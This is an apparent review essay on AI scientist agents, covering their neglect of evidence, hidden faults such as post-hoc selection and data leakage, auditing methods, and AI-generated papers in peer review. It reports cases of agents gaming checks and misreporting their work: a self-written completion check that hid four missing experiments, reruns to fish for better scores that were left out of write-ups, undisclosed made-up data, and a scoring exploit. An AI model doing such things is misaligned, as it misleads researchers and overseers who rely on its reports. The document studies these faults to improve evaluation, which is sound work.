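Ríos-García and colleagues examined agents' written reasoning to see whether the agents responded to evidence. The tasks covered eight domains. In four, the agent mostly carries out a known procedure: simulating molecules, building models of surfaces, predicting material properties with machine learning, or operating an atomic force microscope. In three, it has to work out something hidden, such as a molecule's structure from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls in between. The base models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. One scaffold had the model write out its reasoning between tool calls, while the other only gave it the tools.

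The team analysed the reasoning in 626 of the more than 25,000 runs, all from the first scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments. In a second pass, it drew arrows between them, for example from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a hypothesis it contradicted. Software then searched the resulting graphs for patterns. It counted a hypothesis with no arrow to a test as an untested claim, and evidence with no arrow to a later step as ignored.

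Agents ignored evidence in 68% of these runs, made untested claims in 53%, and revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it in 26%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed a molecule and simulated its spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

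A single lapse is enough to put a run in the 68%, and the labelling instructions counted every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. This may be why the rate was higher for known procedures (82%) than for tasks that required hypotheses (60%). The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. The rate of unresolved contradictions is more informative, and it suggests a serious fault that is less common than the headline figures imply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each left a contradiction unresolved in about a quarter of their runs, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in 8%.

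The labels seem fairly accurate. Experts who reviewed 25 of the runs agreed with 95.7% of the labels, although it is easier to accept a label that a model has supplied than to choose the same one independently. The labelling model read each run in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it may have missed cases where an agent used a result much later.

Newer base models have superseded all three, and the differences among the three suggest that newer models may give different results. According to the paper's main table, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of its runs, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B. A passage in the appendix gives much lower figures, but the table is consistent with the overall rate of 26%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also ignored evidence in the largest share of runs, 81%, perhaps because it made more tool calls and so had more evidence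 to ignore.

Human scientists neglect evidence too, and without a human comparison nobody knows how a chemist's notes would score on the same measures. Ríos-García and colleagues, like Mo, point out that scientists face outside checks that agents don't. But an agent's result could be as well supported as a scientist's if people checked it as thoroughly.

### Starting from someone else's reasoning

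Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether agents do better when they start from a partly finished run. They chose tasks on which agents sometimes succeeded, copied steps from an earlier run into the new agent's conversation, and repeated the tool calls so that the results were current. In tasks that required predicting material properties, just one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. In the spectra, ion and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run.

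Steps from failed runs lowered success rates the most in the spectra and ion tasks. Agents given nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. They seem to have continued the faulty reasoning instead of checking it. But the experiment measured success, not how agents used evidence, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, so it could use a result without mentioning it, or mention a result that made no difference. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, Subbarao Kambhampati compares a reasoning model to a person who makes exercise noises over the phone to a fitness trainer without exercising.

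Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, avoid this problem by changing the evidence and checking whether the answer changes. They argue that no record of a single run, however complete and accurate, can establish whether an answer depended on the data. Two agents could take identical steps on the original data and differ only when the data change.

Their main test used 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they made three altered versions of the data: one shuffled in a way that didn't affect the answer, one with the decisive evidence removed, and one with the evidence reversed so that it supported a different option. Before the runs, they chose a statistic for each question that identifies the option the data support, and used it to confirm that each edit had worked.

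For example, one question is which of four genes marks endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 in the second version of the data, and in the third they swapped its values with those of PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells. All 16 runs gave the right answer on the original data. After the deletion, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left". Only three runs reported that the question could no longer be answered from the data, and only five switched to PAX7 after the swap.

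Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy as the share of runs in which the agent answers correctly on the original data, changes its answer or flags the problem when the evidence is missing, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is reversed.

| Base model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
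| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Some of these failures are defensible. The agents had to pick one of four options, and ruling out the other three is a reasonable way to choose. After the evidence was removed, Claude agents chose the original answer less than half as often when Zhang and Li offered "insufficient data" as an option. A biologist who saw PAX7 marking endothelial cells might also suspect a labelling error. However, in most runs where agents kept the original answer after a reversal, they never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary only slightly more often (67%, compared with 61% overall for the Claude agents).

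Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this behaviour. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, the Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, but their accuracy with data barely changed. The agents also followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the data, but often didn't rely on the analysis when they recognised the genes.

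This is encouraging for research on new questions, where a model has no answer to remember. The danger is greater when the model has a strong expectation, such as that rain puts people off cycling. The bicycle company could test for this by shuffling the rainfall figures across days and rerunning the agent several times. If the agent usually still reported an effect, its original report would be very weak evidence of one.

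An LLM judge is a poor substitute for testing whether a system's answer changes when the evidence is reversed. Zhang and Li gave LLM judges the original answer key and a condensed record of each run. When the evidence was reversed, a run that followed it had only about a 12% chance of outscoring one that ignored it. Instructing the judges to grade whether the data supported the answer raised that chance to more than 70%.

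### Right answers by wrong mechanisms

Whether an agent followed the evidence can matter even when other people can confirm its result. The confirmed finding holds either way, but scientists also use the explanation of a finding to predict what will happen under other conditions, and repeating the original experiment may not reveal that the explanation is wrong.

In *Position*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Eulig (2026) calls this failure "correct answer, wrong mechanism". Eulig gave agents a simulation of a light detector embedded in ice and asked whether photon arrival times could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons at both 10 and 20 metres from the detector.

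In five runs, Claude Opus 4.6 was free to choose its own measure but never found one that worked across the range of distances. In three of these runs, it calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's time span. At 10 metres, the average share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agents attributed to light from electrons arriving in a sharper initial burst.

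In fact, muons produce the sharper burst. Electrons produce many more photons at 10 metres, and a few late ones stretch the time span so that most of the others fall in its first quarter. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only about four photons, the difference disappeared. Someone who repeated the experiment at 10 metres would have confirmed the result and might therefore have trusted the explanation more.

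Eulig found this failure in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. Eulig was the only person to classify the runs, and presents them as evidence that the failure exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

In another five runs, the instructions included the false claim that electrons have the higher share of early photons. All five agents computed the share, found the opposite and rejected the claim, so they responded to evidence as the counterfactual argument requires. But one of them then chose a different measure and defended it with a claim that its own data contradicted. It said that muon photons have an intrinsic spread of 10–15 nanoseconds, although its data gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

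Eulig proposes using the agent's explanation to predict what happens under conditions the agent didn't use to support it, then checking that prediction against data. In the bicycle project, if the agent's explanation about commuters is right, the effect should be weaker at weekends. This kind of check would have caught four of the seven failures. Catching the other three required a measure already known to be sound, which scientists working on a new problem may not have. Eulig also designed the checks after classifying the failures, so their success rate on new cases is unknown.

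### Open research problems

The experiments so far used questions with known answers. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and say what a good follow-up would have to achieve. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects. None of the 135 resulting papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, which tests, for example, whether the reported numbers match the logs.

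A paper fails if it misses a single condition, so agents with the same overall score of zero still differed widely. GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers and met 84% of the individual research requirements. GPT-5.6-Sol passed the check on six papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, which could have biased the results towards its own papers.

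The reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 papers. This happened in 14 of Claude Opus 5's 15 papers, five of Claude Opus 5.5's and none of GPT-6-Astra's. The failure seems to become less common as base models improve, although the Claude and GPT models ran in different scaffolds, which may have contributed to the difference.

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 of them the agents had been too lenient in checking their own work. In one project, Claude Fable 5 left four of its planned experiments out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion check that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the check couldn't detect the missing four and reported that all 41 experiments had finished.

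In 34 attempts, agents recognised that they had missed a requirement but carried on anyway or only documented the shortfall. Documenting it is honest, and a scientist with limited time might do the same, but the agents in this benchmark had no time limit and could return to their work up to five times.

### Whether a better scaffold helps

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot fix these failures, because the choice of scaffold explained little of their agents' success. Yet the agent that used the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol made explicit belief updates, while a planning agent with the same base model made none. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ríos-García and colleagues tested only simple scaffolds and acknowledge that their scores do not show what is possible in general.

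A more ambitious scaffold can make a large difference. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes an agent express its hypotheses as competing causal models, each specifying which quantities affect which others and by how much. The agent chooses an experiment for which the models predict different results, and records those predictions before running it. It then revises the models that were wrong and discards any revision that conflicts with earlier results.

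On a benchmark that requires agents to discover unfamiliar physical laws, this scaffold raised GPT-5.5's success rate on the first attempt from 7% to 56%. With the older GPT-5.4, the rate rose from 2% to 38%, so the better scaffold helped much more than the newer base model. With four other methods of improving agents, GPT-5.5's rate was at most 11%, which suggests that most changes to a scaffold do little and that how an agent handles its hypotheses matters a lot. But the benchmark suits this approach, because the agent can easily run many experiments on a system that equations describe well.

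The benefit of a scaffold can also depend on the base model. When Eulig required agents to follow five steps, including challenging their own conclusions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave no wrong mechanisms in five runs, but both Gemini models did in their only runs. Takahara and Mizoguchi found that GPT-5.5 registered an average of 14.7 hypotheses per run under their protocol, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4.1. They describe the protocol as a complement to a capable base model, not a replacement for one.

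Their experiment doesn't show that the agent's beliefs depended on the evidence, because the agent chose each new probability itself and nobody reran the experiment with different results. Zhang and Li's method could test this. If the agent in the bicycle project raised its belief in the rain hypothesis to 0.9, the company could restore the registry to its state before the decisive result, supply the opposite result, and see whether the belief fell.

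## Finding hidden faults in AI-run experiments

An agent can consider every result it gets and still mislead readers through post-hoc selection, which means trying many options, seeing their final results, and reporting only the best one as if it had been the only attempt. Readers can't detect this from the finished paper because the reported number is real. Other faults, such as swapping the dataset for an easier one, can be just as hard to detect without a record of the run.

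### The best of twenty guesses

Suppose an agent writes 20 programs to answer two-choice questions and tests them all on the same 100 questions. None of the programs works, so each guesses at random. A program gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5. The highest of 20 such scores lies about 1.87 standard deviations above the average, so the best program will typically score about

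50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59

One guessing program would score 59 or more only about 4% of the time, so a reader told only about that one might reasonably think it had learned something. With 20 guessing programs, the chance that at least one scores 59 or more is about 60%. On 100 new questions, the winner would score 50 on average.

The error shrinks as the test grows. With 10,000 questions, the best of 20 guessing programs would score only about 50.9%.

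Machine-learning researchers avoid the problem by splitting their data into three parts. They fit each method on a training set, choose between methods on a validation set, and use the test set once, at the end. In the bicycle project, the fourth year of data is the test set, so the agent shouldn't use it to choose between periods of rainfall.

### Four faults in two systems

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the template-free AI Scientist v2, for post-hoc selection and three other faults. They couldn't use well-known datasets because the base models' training data probably included information about them. With such a dataset, a good result might come from memorization, and a system might favor the dataset only because it was well known.

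The team therefore invented a task in which each example is a row of symbols in four shapes and four colours, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects the row. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. Because the team wrote the rules, it knew how hard each dataset was.

The first fault was choosing easy benchmarks, the shared datasets on which researchers compare methods. The team offered 20 datasets under random five-letter names and asked the systems to choose four. Each dataset came with an invented best published score, or baseline, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the order changed every time.

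Seeing the baselines evidently led The AI Scientist v2 to favour easy datasets. The easiest of five difficulty levels made up 47.1% of its choices when it could see the baselines and 18.0% when it couldn't, compared with 20% for an even spread. But it chose datasets before running any experiments, and a high baseline is hard to improve on, so this looks more like a bias towards high scores than a plan to beat them. Only about a third of its ideas named any benchmarks.

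The second fault was data leakage, which occurs when a method gets information from the test set before it is tested. The team flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that had found the hidden rule would score only about 80% or 70%, respectively. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

Neither system peeked in its 20 runs, but v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its runs, where it used a smaller sample of the data or made up its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. v2's papers sometimes left it out too. Agent Laboratory wrote in one log that made-up data would allow faster training or prototyping. That is a fair reason to use such data in a trial run, but not in the published results.

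*Beyond Execution* (2026) calls such departures "methodological hallucinations", because the code runs without errors but no longer carries out the planned experiment. Instructions can encourage them. According to a summary in PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals AI scientist systems lack academic integrity*, seven language models all made up data when a task's data were missing. But under the instructions in that benchmark, *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), agents must not stop because of missing data and must make reasonable assumptions. The models may therefore have made up some of the data because they were following instructions, although an agent could follow them and still disclose in its report that the data were invented.

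The third fault was reporting only the most flattering measure of success. Luo and colleagues defined two measures of the form

weighted accuracy = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 if the answer for row i is correct and 0 if it isn't. In one measure, the weight wᵢ is the number of different shapes in the row, and in the other it is the number of different colours. The team then mislabelled some of the test rows that had all four shapes, or all four colours, which lowered one measure more than the other.

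When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where the colour measure gave the better-looking result. When the colour measure came first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of its 40 runs and neither in 16, often substituting its own. The choices were arbitrary but mostly didn't favour the better-looking result.

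### Swapping the test scores

To test for post-hoc selection, the team examined the step where each system compares its attempts and chooses one to develop or report. The team took five attempts from each of 20 projects, choosing attempts that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test sets. It then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system made 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones. If a system ignored test scores, as it should at this stage, reversing them would not affect its choices.

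| Attempt chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | v2, original | v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| One of the middle three | 20.5% | 46.5% | 18.0% | 19.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

With the original scores, v2 never chose the worst-trained attempt. After the reversal it chose that attempt 49% of the time.

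A test score is good evidence of how a method will do on new data, but once v2 has used the score to pick a winner, the winner needs a fresh test. The experiment shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much they inflate the published results. The test set had 10,000 examples, so luck alone would have added little to the winner's score, but it could add a lot on a test set of 100.

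Developers could remove much of the problem by hiding test scores from the model that makes the choice. "Misconduct", the word used in NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, describes this fault poorly because the systems' designers gave the model scores it shouldn't have seen at that stage.

### Rerunning until the score improves

A base model can also create the problem itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI measured the results against a recent human method that neither model had seen.

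When progress stalled, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Both wrote in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measures, while Sol left them out of its write-up entirely. Without the gains from rerunning, and after an adjustment for training time, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Fable 5's achieved none.

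The write-ups also detailed the new mechanisms, which did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader could check every sentence and still come away with the wrong impression. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by building on a partial copy of the human method, which it had probably seen in training. It didn't mention the method, although the researchers found it had searched the starting code for the method's name.

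This was a single task, so it doesn't show how common such write-ups are. But the fault evidently persisted even though these models are much stronger than the ones in the 2025 experiments.

### What an auditor can find

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault they collected 200 projects, half of which had it, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They gave the auditor a description of the task and rules for spotting the fault. In one condition it also received the finished paper, and in the other it received the paper, run record and code.

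| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy with record and code | Faults detected with record and code | False alarms with record and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| Overall | 51% | 74% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor did about as well as random guessing with only the paper. The record and code helped with every fault, but the auditor received them together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

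The team planted two of the faults, data leakage and misuse of measures, because they were rare or absent in the systems' own work. For leakage, it changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the log to match. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the detection rates for these two are less certain to hold for real papers.

An accuracy of 74% is also less useful when faults are uncommon, because more of the flagged papers are sound. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 AI-generated papers, of which 100 are faulty. At its overall rates, the auditor would flag 78 of the faulty papers and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so only about 22% of the 348 flagged papers would be faulty. If half of the papers submitted were faulty, that share would be about 72%.

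The audit is more helpful for the papers it doesn't flag. In the first example, 22 of the 652 unflagged papers are faulty, or about 3%, compared with 10% before the audit. A conference could use the audit to decide which papers to examine first, but shouldn't reject a paper because of a flag.

Some flags counted as false alarms may point to real faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) examined 20 flags an automated auditor raised on scientific code that had passed its tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its description, while others arose from contradictions in the benchmark's instructions. The study didn't establish how many flags were right.

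### When developers audit their own systems

ScientistTwo, Google's system for improving on published methods, comes with an audit of its papers. The audit originated with an earlier Google system, which *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents. The audit reruns the code, compares the score with the one in the paper, and looks up each reference in scholarly databases. Language models then judge whether the code broke the task's rules and whether the paper describes the method the code uses.

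Meng and colleagues audited 75 papers by five systems and found what looks like post-hoc selection in The AI Scientist v2. Only 5 of the 12 v2 scores they could check matched. In four of the seven failures, the paper presented code from one experiment and the score from another. For example, one solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which came from a later experiment that changed one component. One of the four papers reported a score that was too low, so these errors did not always make the results look better.

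*Beyond fabrication* (2026) found the same kind of error in papers by nine research agents. Most of the unsupported numbers in these papers were real values from a different experiment, measure or run. An auditor who checks only whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files will accept almost all of them.

Nam and colleagues report that all 49 papers they checked from ScientistTwo passed four checks. Every score was reproducible, no solution broke the rules, all 1,814 references existed, and every paper described its code accurately. The system has three repair agents that look for the same faults as three of these checks. Without them, 1 of 50 solutions broke the rules, 19 of 1,840 references were made up, and 11 of 50 papers misdescribed their code.

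The repairs probably improved the papers. The result for references is the easiest to believe, because anyone can look up a reference. The result for method descriptions is less certain. In the repair step, one language model compared the paper with the code so that another could correct the paper. The audit then used language models to make much the same comparison, so it may well have missed the same mistakes.

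The audit of ScientistOne missed a fault in the developers' own system. One of its solutions raised its score by rearranging a table's columns, which exploited a gap in the scoring program. Only one of five LLM judges objected, so the published results list no violations for ScientistOne, but they count one against a competitor for a similar trick. Meng and colleagues disclose the case in a footnote and acknowledge that they didn't measure how many faults the audit misses.

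None of the four checks covers post-hoc selection. If an auditor reran the best of the 20 guessing programs on the same questions with the same random settings, the program would score 59 again and pass. ScientistTwo uses the full benchmark both to choose which idea to write up and to measure how well that idea did. Some of the 25.2% average improvement that Nam and colleagues report may therefore be luck, even though every score is reproducible.

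A developer's audit can show that a system passes certain checks, which outsiders can repeat if they have the code and records. But the developer chooses which faults to look for and who judges them. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second judge passed twice as many submissions in a sample as the official judge did. A good test of ScientistTwo's audit would be for outsiders to plant faults in its papers and count how many the audit finds. Other tools could provide a second check. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents one such tool, ReAgent, which reads and runs the code behind a paper.

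### Requiring run records

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the run record and code with every AI-generated paper, and audit them. Their experiment strongly supports this, because the auditor could barely detect faults from the papers alone. Epoch AI's researchers likewise needed the transcripts to learn what the models had written about their reruns.

Checking the flags takes the most work. In the example of 1,000 papers, someone would have to investigate 348 flags, most of them false. Rerunning the final code is often cheap, but repeating the whole search for an idea is expensive. ScientistTwo, for example, takes two to three days and costs about $3,800 per paper.

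AI may make some of this checking easier. *Researchers presented 6000 papers at a major meeting* (Zhao, 2026) reports on a competition to use AI to reproduce results from a machine-learning conference. The winner manages cybersecurity risk at a bank and doesn't consider himself an AI researcher.

Records can also contain private material, such as the journeys of the bicycle company's customers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests storing the reasoning, data and code of AI scientists at least temporarily, so that people can analyse them later. A journal could keep such records confidential and open them only if someone questioned the paper. This would also reduce the amount of checking.

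Even a complete record can be hard to use. Queen and colleagues gave three AI auditors the record of a coding agent that had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. A warning about this reuse had disappeared from the agent's report, and all three missed the deletion. The evidence was in the record, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

A dishonest author could also tamper with a record, for example by editing logs to hide data leakage. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match leakage they had planted. Linked hashes, like those in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, would reveal such edits if the journal had received a copy of the hashes before the author changed the record.

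Hashes wouldn't reveal runs that the author never submitted. An author could run a system 20 times, choose the most impressive paper and attach a complete, unaltered record of that one run. To prevent this, a journal would need to know how many runs there had been, perhaps by requiring authors to register each one before it starts. Authors could still leave some unregistered, unless the company that provides the base model confirmed the number.

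## Peer review as a test of AI-generated research

An auditor who has the run record can find faults that don't show in the finished paper, but conference reviewers work mainly from the paper. Some developers nevertheless treat acceptance as evidence that their systems can do research. Acceptance is not very strong evidence of a paper's quality, and it is weaker evidence of the system's ability, because people may have discarded many other papers first or helped with the one they submitted.

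### The workshop trial

The AI Scientist's developers ran the best-known trial at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invited papers about the limits of deep learning, including ideas that had failed. With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers that the system had written without human editing. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 papers came from AI, but not which ones.

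One paper tested the proposal about handling new combinations of familiar parts and reported that the idea had failed. Its scores of 6, 7 and 6 put it in the top 45% of submissions, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance. The team had decided in advance to withdraw any accepted paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* explains that researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as those written by humans.

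At a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, about two of three typical papers would be accepted, so one acceptance out of three is below average. It is also a poor estimate of how often the system writes an acceptable paper. Even if each paper had only a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one being accepted would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

The three papers were also heavily selected. Yamada and colleagues took two ideas from a pool of 25 and the third from a pool of 136. For the successful paper, they chose one of eight experimental attempts and one of 24 drafts. They weren't looking for impressive results, which makes this less objectionable than post-hoc selection.

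The developers later examined the successful paper's code and found that about 57% of the test examples also appeared in the training data. This overlap matters because the study tested whether networks can handle new combinations. If the method had raised accuracy on new examples by ten percentage points and left accuracy on the repeated ones unchanged, the test would have shown a rise of only about four points. The paper's negative result is therefore less secure than it seemed. None of the main criticisms in the developers' summary of the reviews concerned the overlap.

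The paper also described its method unclearly. The system had added a penalty that acted on the network's inputs, but the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 thought it acted on the network's hidden state, its running memory of what it has read. This reviewer called the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state interesting, so part of the praise was for an experiment the system hadn't run. One of the reviewers who gave it a 6 chose a confidence level indicating that they quite likely had not understood central parts of the paper. These lapses are ordinary in reviewing and benefit human authors too, but they mean the scores are better evidence that the paper was plausible and suited the workshop than that its experiment was sound.

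### Zochi's conference paper

A main conference is a harder test than a workshop. ACL (2025), the leading conference on natural language processing, received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for its main programme, about one in five. One was a paper by Zochi, an AI scientist system from the company Intology, on a method for getting a language model to break its safety rules over the course of a conversation. In its announcement, posted on the forum LessWrong as *zochi publishes a paper*, Intology reports that the final review score put the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions.

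Intology calls this the first time an AI system has independently passed peer review at a conference of this rank, though people had a larger part in it than "independently" suggests. They gave Zochi its subject, "novel jailbreaking methods". Intology says the system then chose the approach, designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper. People made the figures, fixed the formatting and minor writing errors, checked all the results and code over several rounds of internal review, and wrote the replies to the reviewers.

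The checking and the replies are the most important of these contributions. If the people who checked the code had found training examples in the test set, they could have asked for the experiment to be redone before any reviewer saw it. Mo argued that scientists can trust one another partly because they can ask follow-up questions. Here people answered the reviewers' questions, so the reviewers were testing Intology's staff as well as Zochi. The acceptance is good evidence that the paper met ACL's standard, and that Zochi can do much of the work for such a paper when people choose which paper to submit and check it first.

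Even a paper written with no human help could be accepted by luck. NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, sent some of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Zochi's high score makes luck a less likely explanation than for a borderline paper. But generating papers is cheap, so a less scrupulous developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances.

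### Asking the people who know the answer

Kirgis and colleagues propose a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They take the central question of a good paper that isn't yet public, give it to an agent, and ask the paper's authors to grade the agent's work. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

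The team used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of forecasting model no longer resemble its training data, as might happen to the bicycle company's model if a new metro line opened. Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source scaffold, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, further credits for experiments, and web access. The team fixed a software bug, extended the original deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but gave no scientific advice.

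The original authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They praised the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems themselves. The problems began when the agents' first ideas failed.

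The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within 14 hours, often after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". When AI reviewers criticised a study's design, the agents mostly added caveats or claimed less instead of designing a better study. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

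However, Kirgis and colleagues checked the agents' logs and code for experiments that the final papers hid or misrepresented, and found none. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted those claims, whereas the agents in Epoch AI's experiment left out or played down their reruns. Passing an integrity audit therefore does not show that a paper contributes much.

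Two failures are too few to show how often agents fail. A system that satisfied the authors on half of such questions would fail both times in a quarter of experiments like this one. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the team had already argued publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely any time soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had made no progress.

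The logs are more informative than the two scores because they show how the agents went wrong. The pattern was similar when the team gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. That agent also tested its ideas on too little data, although it overspent early and used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The graders' bias can't explain the exploration that ended after five hours or the missed page limits. The experiment is good evidence that these models could do the engineering for a research project but lacked the judgement to rescue a failing one. Newer models have since replaced both, and may do better.

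### AI reviews of human papers

Experts who have spent months on a question are scarce, so many developers use AI reviewers instead. Some recent evidence in favour of AI reviews is strong. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with human ones from rapidPeer, a service that Harvard University set up to help academics improve their drafts before submitting them to a journal. rapidPeer chooses its reviewers carefully and pays them well. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

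The study covered 124 papers and 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once using the same guidelines as the human reviewers and once using a specially written prompt and web searches. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the AI and human reviews and favored the AI reviews by wide margins on every criterion. The AI reviews cited no made-up sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

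A language model may prefer text written by another language model, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, checked the reviews' claims against the papers, and asked former journal editors to judge a sample without knowing which reviews the AI wrote. The editors preferred the AI reviews too. King and Worthington didn't measure whether following the AI's advice improved the papers.

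Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers who built the tool CMU Paper Reviewer had expert scientists judge reviews one comment at a time. GPT-5.2's reviews were at least as good as those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, which suggests that the model roughly matches the best reviewer. GPT-5.2 is older than the model King and Worthington used, so this result and theirs may both be accurate.

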